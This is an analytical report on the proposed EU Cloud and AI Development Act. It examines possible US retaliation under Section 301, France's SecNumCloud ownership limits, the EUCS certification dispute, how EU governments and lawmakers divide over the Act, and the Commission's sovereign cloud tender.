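If the United States retaliated, it would most likely use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The law lets the Trade Representative investigate a foreign government's measures, either after a company petitions for it or on its own initiative. The office must request consultations with the foreign government and seek public comments, and it normally has 12 months to decide. If it finds that a measure is discriminatory or unreasonable and burdens American commerce, it can impose tariffs on goods, or fees and restrictions on services, even in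 an unrelated industry.

Levels 3 and 4 would probably meet the American legal test easily. The statute counts a refusal of national treatment as discrimination, and it has no public order exception like the one the EU would rely on at the WTO. The Trade Representative would have a reason to describe the problem as discrimination rather than a breach of the GPA, because the statute directs the office to use the GPA's dispute procedure for alleged breaches of that agreement. Tariffs imposed on that basis would probably violate America's own WTO commitments, but the EU would face the same blocked appeal system if it complained.

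The United States government could act before the Act becomes law. In 2020 the US Trade Representative investigated digital services taxes that ten governments, including the EU, had adopted or were considering. It closed the EU part of the investigation the following year because the EU had not adopted a tax. It could likewise investigate the Act while it is still a proposal, and Parliament and the Council would then vote under the threat of tariffs.

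Section 301 has become more important since February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 emergency powers law does not authorise tariffs. Trump had imposed most of his 2025 tariffs on European goods under that law. A Section 301 case takes longer and requires a published finding, but it gives tariffs a firmer legal basis.

In December 2025 the Trade Representative also threatened to retaliate against European service companies with fees or restrictions, and named SAP, Capgemini and the French AI company Mistral among the possible targets. SAP and Capgemini would be awkward targets in a dispute over the Act, because SAP told the Commission that new sovereignty rules were unnecessary and Capgemini co-owns the company that runs Microsoft's technology in France.

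As of 21 July 2026, American lawmakers were still asking for a Section 301 case about the two platform laws, which suggests that none was open then. The accounts of Rubio's memo do not mention a Section 301 case about the Act.

### The Commission's answer

The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly to the November memo. Its general position has been that foreign companies remain welcome if they meet the required level and that the EU decides its own laws. A progress report from the Council comes closest to a diplomatic reassurance. According to EconoTimes, it describes the proposal as intended to keep most of the market open to "like-minded partners". This is true of public purchasing if governments organise it as the Commission expects, but the United States is unlikely to pass the test for partners at level 3.

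After the June order against Anthropic, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The same day, she said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty and called for the swift adoption of measures to reduce dependence.

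The Commission had said a day earlier that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. American critics make nearly the same request about the Act. In both cases a government restricted, or proposed to restrict, foreigners on security grounds without judging them individually. The American order was harsher because it gave users no time to prepare and affected private customers as well as governments. The Act would go through a legislature and give public buyers notice and exceptions. Still, the Commission would struggle to object in principle to a partner's blanket rule while proposing level 4.

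### How much leverage each side has

In 2024 the EU bought about €482 billion of services from the United States and sold it about €334 billion, according to the Commission's trade statistics. This €148 billion deficit gives the EU leverage in the trade talks. But the EU had a surplus of nearly €200 billion in goods, with exports of €532 billion to the United States, so its manufacturers have more to lose from tariffs than American ones do.

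The services figures only roughly measure the digital trade at issue. They include consulting, finance and transport, as well as large licence payments between American companies and their Irish subsidiaries. Some of what a European customer pays for cloud services appears in these statistics as a payment for intellectual property, and some stays in Europe because the hyperscalers spend it on local staff and data centres.

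The contracts that levels 3 and 4 would close are worth little by comparison. The Commission estimates that they make up at most about 11% of public contracts, and the table applies that estimate to a market of €61 billion. Public bodies account for roughly 6% of that market using ECIPE's ratio of essential companies' spending to governments', or 17% if essential companies spend only five times as much as governments.

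| Case | Annual spending affected, at 2024 market size |
|---|---|
| Levels 3 and 4, public bodies at 6% of the market | About €0.4 billion |
| Levels 3 and 4, public bodies at 17% of the market | About €1.1 billion |
| Upper levels extended to a quarter of essential companies' spending as well | About €15 billion |
| One extra percentage point of US tariff on EU goods | About €5 billion in duties |

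These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The market is growing, sensitive systems may cost more than average ones, and the estimates treat governments and essential companies as if they were the whole market. American importers would also pay much of any tariff. Even so, a tariff of one percentage point on European goods would involve several times as much money as the public contracts at levels 3 and 4. If only those contracts are counted, the United States could threaten far more harm than the Act would cause American companies.

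The third case explains why Washington might still take the Act seriously. If the Commission used Article 31 to make banks and energy companies buy at the upper levels, American companies could lose billions of euros a year. A European precedent could also spread to countries such as Malaysia, which makes Rubio's complaint about rules becoming entrenched easier to understand. A firm limit on Article 31 would therefore be a valuable concession to the United States, and court and police systems would still be protected.

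Since December 2023, the EU has had a legal instrument for resisting threats of this kind, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to force a change in EU policy. The Commission first examines the case, and member states then vote by qualified majority on whether it amounts to coercion. If negotiations fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, restrictions on services or exclusion from public contracts.

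Using that instrument against American clouds would be painful, though, because European governments and companies depend on them and would have to migrate abruptly, whereas the Act would spread the migration over years. A threat against advertising or consulting services would be more believable, because customers could replace them more easily. The United States also wants European cooperation on AI and semiconductors. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November that Europeans were holding back on one such project, which gives Brussels some bargaining power outside trade.

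Past disputes leave it unclear whether the EU or the United States would yield. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. France kept its tax even after the United States announced tariffs of 25% on $1.3 billion of French goods in 2020, and the United States suspended those tariffs before collecting them. The EU is closer to France than to Canada in economic weight and in its record of resisting, but its 27 governments would have to stay united.

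### Whether American pressure changed the text

The proposal's structure is the best evidence that the Commission adjusted it in advance. Foreign control disqualifies a provider only at level 3 and above, and Propp sees the four levels as partly an attempt to head off American objections. The timing also fits, since the Commission had planned to publish the Act in late 2025 or early 2026, while the trade framework was still new, but did not do so until June.

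This evidence is circumstantial. Even without American pressure, the Commission had good reasons to keep most public purchasing open. European providers cannot yet replace everything the hyperscalers sell, a stricter law would cost public bodies more, and European companies such as SAP had also objected. Large EU proposals are also often late for ordinary reasons. A dated draft with a stricter control test, followed by a softer draft after an American intervention, would be much stronger evidence, but no such pair of drafts seems to be public.

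Since June, American actions have visibly strengthened support for the Act. After the block on Anthropic's models, Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" and was willing to use it. Aura Salla, from the Parliament's largest group, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The News International reports that Trump's threats of tariffs, sanctions and territorial seizures against allies have added to European anxiety. A threat of "devastating" retaliation may frighten exporters, but it also supports the Commission's claim that dependence on American technology is a political risk.

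Parliament and the Council could still soften the control test or add procurement partners to Article 18 before the last quarter of 2027, the Council's target for adoption. If they did, American pressure would be one possible explanation, but its effect would be hard to isolate. CCIA Europe has asked for both changes, and associations from Japan, Canada and Australia want a more open law for their own reasons.

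## How EU governments and lawmakers divide over ownership rules

European governments were arguing about foreign-owned cloud providers well before the Commission proposed the Act. France already limits foreign shareholdings in the providers it trusts with sensitive data. Its attempt to write similar limits into an EU certificate failed in 2024, largely because other EU governments and many European customers opposed them. In the current negotiations, the most visible demands from lawmakers and European industry are for stricter rules.

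### France's limits on foreign shareholders

SecNumCloud is a certificate that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, awards to cloud services. Since March 2022 it has covered ownership as well as technical security. A provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No company based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the provider's capital or votes, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39%. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the provider's directors.

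The certificate is voluntary for providers, but the French state requires its protections for particularly sensitive government data. A wholly owned subsidiary of Amazon or Microsoft therefore cannot compete to host that data.

The Act's control test is more lenient towards some companies than France's SecNumCloud rule, which caps non-EU ownership at 39%. A French provider mostly owned by American pension funds could pass the Act's test but would exceed the French cap. The cap is easier to apply, because an auditor can count shares, but it also excludes companies whose scattered foreign shareholders have little power over them.

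SecNumCloud allows American technology. S3NS, the Thales subsidiary that runs Google's software, obtained the certificate in December 2025. Google can therefore earn money under the French rules as a supplier, but not as the owner and operator of the service.

### How ownership rules entered EUCS and left it

Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, an EU certification scheme replaces national schemes that cover the same ground. The Commission asked the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to design a cloud services scheme, known as EUCS. The first public draft, in December 2020, had no ownership limits. France risked losing control over how its government certified sensitive services, so it had a strong reason to get its requirements into the European scheme.

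France, supported by Italy and Spain, pressed for protection against foreign laws. Later drafts reserved the highest grade for providers headquartered in the EU and free of foreign control. The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland were among the governments that objected. They considered this a political decision that did not belong in a technical scheme, and they worried about cost, choice and trade relations. American technology associations also opposed the requirements, as did European banks and insurers that buy from the hyperscalers.

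In March 2024, a new draft dropped the ownership and headquarters requirements and would only have made providers disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to them. Eighteen European companies, including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, asked governments to restore the requirements. Two months later, 26 industry groups asked governments to leave them out.

The EU Institute for Security Studies, which the European Parliamentary Research Service cites, blames divisions between member states for blocking the EU's cloud cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCS) and delaying other initiatives.

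| Test | Where the provider must be based | Limit on foreign ownership or control |
|---|---|---|
| SecNumCloud since 2022 | EU | 24% for one non-EU company, 39% for all together |
| EUCS draft of 2023, highest grade | EU, including global headquarters | No effective foreign control |
| EUCS draft of March 2024 | No headquarters rule | None, only disclosure |
| The Act, level 3 | EU | No foreign control, unless the Commission has listed the country |
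| The Act, level 4 | EU | No foreign control of the provider or its software |

This history makes it harder to dismiss the objection as American lobbying, since the Netherlands and Sweden had no hyperscalers to protect. Ireland's opposition is less persuasive because Google and Microsoft have their European headquarters there. But the European opponents mainly wanted to protect their own access to services, rather than to prevent unfair treatment of the companies selling them.

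### What the Act takes from the dispute

The Commission has moved the ownership test from technical certification into a law that ministers and the Parliament must vote on, which answers the procedural objection to EUCS. The test is close to the 2023 draft, but the Act adds an exception for listed countries and lets governments decide which uses need the upper levels.

EUCS would still cover the technical requirements. At level 2, a national certificate is enough until the EU has a scheme. At level 4, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a provider needs a "high" certificate under a European scheme. If nothing can substitute for that certificate, no provider can reach level 4 until the EU adopts EUCS, and a government that opposes level 4 could delay it by continuing to hold up EUCS.

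Eurosmart proposes a new article under which recognition would "neither require nor preclude" EU certification. This would remove the bottleneck, but it contradicts the certificate requirements in Annex II, so lawmakers would have to amend both. Eurosmart also proposes letting auditors reuse evidence from certification, which is simpler and would mean a provider does not have to prove twice that it encrypts its customers' data.

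Governments are also negotiating a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* describes the revision as a complement to the Cloud and AI Development Act that also assesses non-technical risks to important technology. A foreign provider that wins concessions in one law could therefore face a similar restriction in the other.

### Where governments stand in the Council

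The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that France and Germany want to use public procurement to build up trustworthy European suppliers. That supports the award criteria in Article 32 more clearly than it supports the control test. Germany has reason to be careful about level 4 because Delos, an SAP subsidiary, runs Microsoft software for German public bodies. Such a service might reach level 3 but would fail the software test at level 4.

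Italy backed ownership rules in the EUCS dispute, but its national cloud strategy lets hyperscalers take part in services for the most critical public data, subject to encryption and operational requirements. Under the Act, Italy would have to reorganise those services or put them below level 4. Finland's government, commenting on data centres, wants to ensure that the benefits of new capacity do not go mainly to companies outside the EU. It could pursue that goal without restricting who sells to ministries.

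The Dutch government opposed the ownership rules in EUCS but has since blocked the American takeover of Solvinity. Blocking the sale of one sensitive company does not commit the government to supporting levels 3 and 4, but it would now find it hard to argue that ownership is irrelevant to security.

The voting rules favour a compromise. To adopt the Act, the Council needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four governments with more than 35% of the population can block it. The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland together have less than 8%, and adding Germany would bring them to about 26%, still short of the 35% needed to block it. France, Italy and Spain have about 39%, so with one more government they could block a version without an ownership test. But if the Act were blocked, foreign providers would still face today's national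 rules, including SecNumCloud, which is stricter than level 3 in some respects.

Ireland chairs the Council's negotiations until the end of December 2026. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reports that critics doubt it can be an honest broker, because they think its government's interests overlap too much with those of big technology companies. Their concern is understandable, since the chair drafts compromise texts. But Ireland will have limited influence over the outcome, because Lithuania takes over in January 2027 and Greece in July, and the Council is aiming for adoption in the last quarter of that year.

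The Council's progress report refers to keeping most of the market open to "like-minded partners", which suggests some sympathy for countries such as Japan, but this is far from an agreement to list them under Article 18.

Two advisory bodies will also give opinions, though neither can amend the Act. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups, was still drafting its opinion in August 2026. The European Committee of the Regions' *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act* names René Jansen, a Dutch member, as responsible for that committee's opinion. The regional committee represents the local authorities that would have to pay for many of the changes.

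### Where the Parliament stands

A year before the proposal, four political parties in the Parliament called for a European definition of a sovereign cloud in a draft report, according to *US cloud providers face more pressure as EU lawmakers urge digital sovereignty* (Newman, 2025). The Industry, Research and Energy Committee, which normally handles digital infrastructure, approved a report on technological sovereignty in June 2025. Sarah Knafo, a French member of a nationalist group, was the report's rapporteur, the member who guides a text through the committee. She said she wanted sensitive data hosted in Europe and European businesses supported in public procurement (European Parliament, 2025).

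The centre-left Socialists and Democrats went further on the eve of the Commission's proposal, calling for European ownership criteria and warning of growing uncertainty in digital cooperation with the United States, according to Agence Europe's *S&D group in European Parliament wants “European ownership criteria”*. Pressure to favour European providers comes from both the centre-left and the nationalist right, but for different reasons. The Socialists and Democrats want platforms under "democratic public governance", while Knafo also campaigns for deregulation.

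The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, has members on both sides. Markeviciute reports that the Swedish member Jörgen Warborn accepts stricter rules for national security but wants less sensitive areas open to foreign investment, because most of the world's wealth is outside the EU. His position is close to the Commission's tiered design and would loosen the Act only if governments had to keep ordinary services at level 1.

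Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the same group, wants a more centralised assessment of risks, which could help or harm foreign providers. A hyperscaler would no longer face 27 different decisions about hospital records, but a single strict decision would shut it out of that business across the EU. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a Polish technology lawyer, instead wants more room for national judgement and a risk-based approach rather than categorical exclusions. He and CCIA Europe both consider the Act too restrictive, but more national judgement could add to the fragmentation that CCIA Europe complains about.

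On 11 November 2026, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* reported that the Parliament had presented a report on the Act aimed at reducing dependence on foreign cloud and AI. Such a report is a step towards a negotiating position. Members normally propose amendments to the rapporteur's draft, the committee votes, and the full Parliament can then confirm or contest the mandate before talks with the Council begin.

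The aims Euronews described, more control over essential technologies and a stronger European industry, suggest tighter rules, but the Parliament could pursue them in different ways. For example, it could give more weight to Union added value without changing the control test. Case law offers some support for this approach. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice suggests EU institutions can include an "EU added value" criterion when they buy a supercomputer. However, the ruling does not remove the conflict with the GPA's ban on offsets.

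### Amendments from the European security industry

Eurosmart has published 20 proposed amendments that members of the Parliament could submit as their own. They are more specific than most of the political statements, and several would strengthen foreign providers' objections.

| Proposed change | Effect on foreign providers |
|---|---|
| Limit the exception for listed countries to levels 1 and 2 | Tightens: closes level 3 to every foreign-controlled provider |
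| End exceptions that let customer data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3 | Tightens: harder for companies that operate globally |
| Require impact assessments and use of levels 3 or 4 in highly critical private sectors | Tightens: could close a large private market |
| Review each listed country at least every three years | Tightens slightly: a listing becomes less secure |
| Limit each recognition to three years | Tightens slightly: all providers must reapply |
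| Raise the procurement target for innovative smaller firms from 25% to 35% | Tightens: less business for hyperscalers |
| Set common standards that create a presumption of compliance | Loosens in practice: results become more predictable |
| Require accreditation for auditors | Mostly neutral: could reduce arbitrary decisions |

The first amendment would apply Article 18 to levels 1 and 2 instead of level 3. Foreign-controlled providers can already reach levels 1 and 2 without a decision on their country, but an authority might read the amendment as requiring one, even for level 1. American companies could then lose access to every level, because the United States would probably fail the conditions. This may be unintended, since Eurosmart says the amendment is meant to keep level 3 distinct. Deleting Article 18 would achieve that without the ambiguity.

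The amendment on private companies would have the largest commercial effect. ECIPE estimates that essential entities spend far more on the cloud than governments do. Even if highly critical companies account for only part of that spending, requiring them to use levels 3 or 4 for all their services would affect far more business than the Commission's rules for governments. Eurosmart includes this requirement in the main text of its paper, but its summary of recommendations mentions only mandatory assessments. The difference matters greatly to a bank that runs on AWS, and lawmakers would need to choose between the two versions before anyone could estimate the cost.

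European companies disagree about how strict the Act should be. Connect Europe, the association of telecommunications operators, asks for "ambitious but proportionate" sovereignty requirements. A ban on foreign software at level 3 would hurt members such as Orange, which co-owns the company that runs Microsoft's technology in France. The association also worries that a few large companies could use their resources to crowd out smaller projects in the planned zones for building data centres faster. The hyperscalers could therefore benefit from the Act's data centre rules even if its procurement rules hurt them.

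### The complaint that American companies have a back door

Some European cloud companies object that the Act leaves too many loopholes for American firms. Hyperscalers can obtain official recognition at level 1 and perhaps level 2, which together cover about 90% of public contracts by the Commission's estimate. European operators can use American software at level 3. A public body can also avoid the required level if no recognised service meets its needs.

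The complaint about recognition is strongest at level 1, where a ministry's press office could describe a service as EU-recognised without explaining that its American owner remains in control. Clearer names for the levels would reduce the confusion without taking contracts away from foreign providers.

The complaint about licensed software is harder to resolve. The EU Institute for Security Studies says that the hyperscalers' regional sovereign clouds could meet several sovereignty requirements but would not fully remove the risk of foreign interference. Mario Draghi's competitiveness report, quoted by the European Parliamentary Research Service, called arrangements with partly foreign infrastructure "Europe's second-best available option today". A ban on American software at level 3 would bring Europe closer to the best option, but it would also disqualify European operators that have built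 their services on that software. Public bodies would then have fewer suppliers and would probably use the exceptions more often.

CISPE also complained that independent European providers could not meet the conditions themselves. Easier audits and lower costs could help with that, while stricter criteria could make it worse. Lawmakers who want to help small European providers may therefore do more by letting them reuse existing security evidence than by adding another ownership requirement.

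Irion and Warso conclude that the Act would mostly preserve the status quo, which gives the European companies some support. Those companies are unhappy that the Act leaves most public contracts open to the American hyperscalers. The hyperscalers are unhappy because it denies them the most sensitive contracts, which also bring prestige and may influence private customers.

### The Commission's own cloud contract

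The Commission has already tried a similar approach in its own purchasing. In October 2025 it opened a tender, worth up to €180 million over six years, to supply EU institutions and agencies with sovereign cloud services. It assessed bids against eight objectives, including legal independence, operations, technology and the supply chain. The top grade requires technology and operations to be under complete EU control and subject only to EU law.

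In April 2026 the Commission chose four offers for a contract it had advertised as sovereign. Three came from Scaleway in France, STACKIT in Germany, and the Luxembourg company Post Telecom with OVHcloud and Clever Cloud. The fourth, from the Belgian telecommunications company Proximus, included S3NS, which uses Google's technology.

Critics of Europe's dependence on American technology can fairly cite this award as an example of that technology entering by the back door, while the hyperscalers can cite it as evidence that European buyers still want it. But all four main contractors are European, and Google's role as a supplier would do little to reassure an American company that wanted to run the service itself. The result closely matches what level 3 of the Act would allow.

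The contract is too small to change the market. It is worth at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of Europe's cloud revenue in 2024. It matters mainly as a model for other public buyers, who could copy the Commission's criteria without waiting for the Act.

### Which changes could pass

Replacing the control test with technical criteria would best meet the non-EU objections. CCIA Europe and its members want this, but it has little visible support among the governments and parliamentary groups that have spoken about the Act. The March 2024 draft of EUCS shows that such a reversal is possible, and LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) warned in late November that the advantage for European providers might disappear from the final text. Since the 2024 reversal, however, the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and the June 2026 order against Anthropic have made it politically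 harder to ignore ownership.

Easier access for trusted partners has better prospects. Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act* supports openness to them, and the Council's language about like-minded partners suggests similar openness. Easier access would help Japanese, British and Canadian companies, but not American ones unless lawmakers also relaxed the conditions on surveillance and sanctions.

A limit on extending the rules to private companies could also attract European support. CCIA Europe wants full legislative scrutiny, and Connect Europe is concerned about indirect effects on private companies. European banks and energy companies would pay much of the cost of an extension, so their governments have a reason to consider a limit. Eurosmart and Nextcloud want to extend the rules further, which would greatly widen a dispute now limited to government contracts.

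The Socialists and Democrats and the 25 European cloud executives clearly support European ownership criteria. Applying the criteria at level 2 would end most of foreign providers' remaining access to sensitive contracts. Applying them at levels 3 and 4 would change less, because the Act already excludes most foreign-controlled providers there. European companies with many foreign shareholders might lose the most at those levels.
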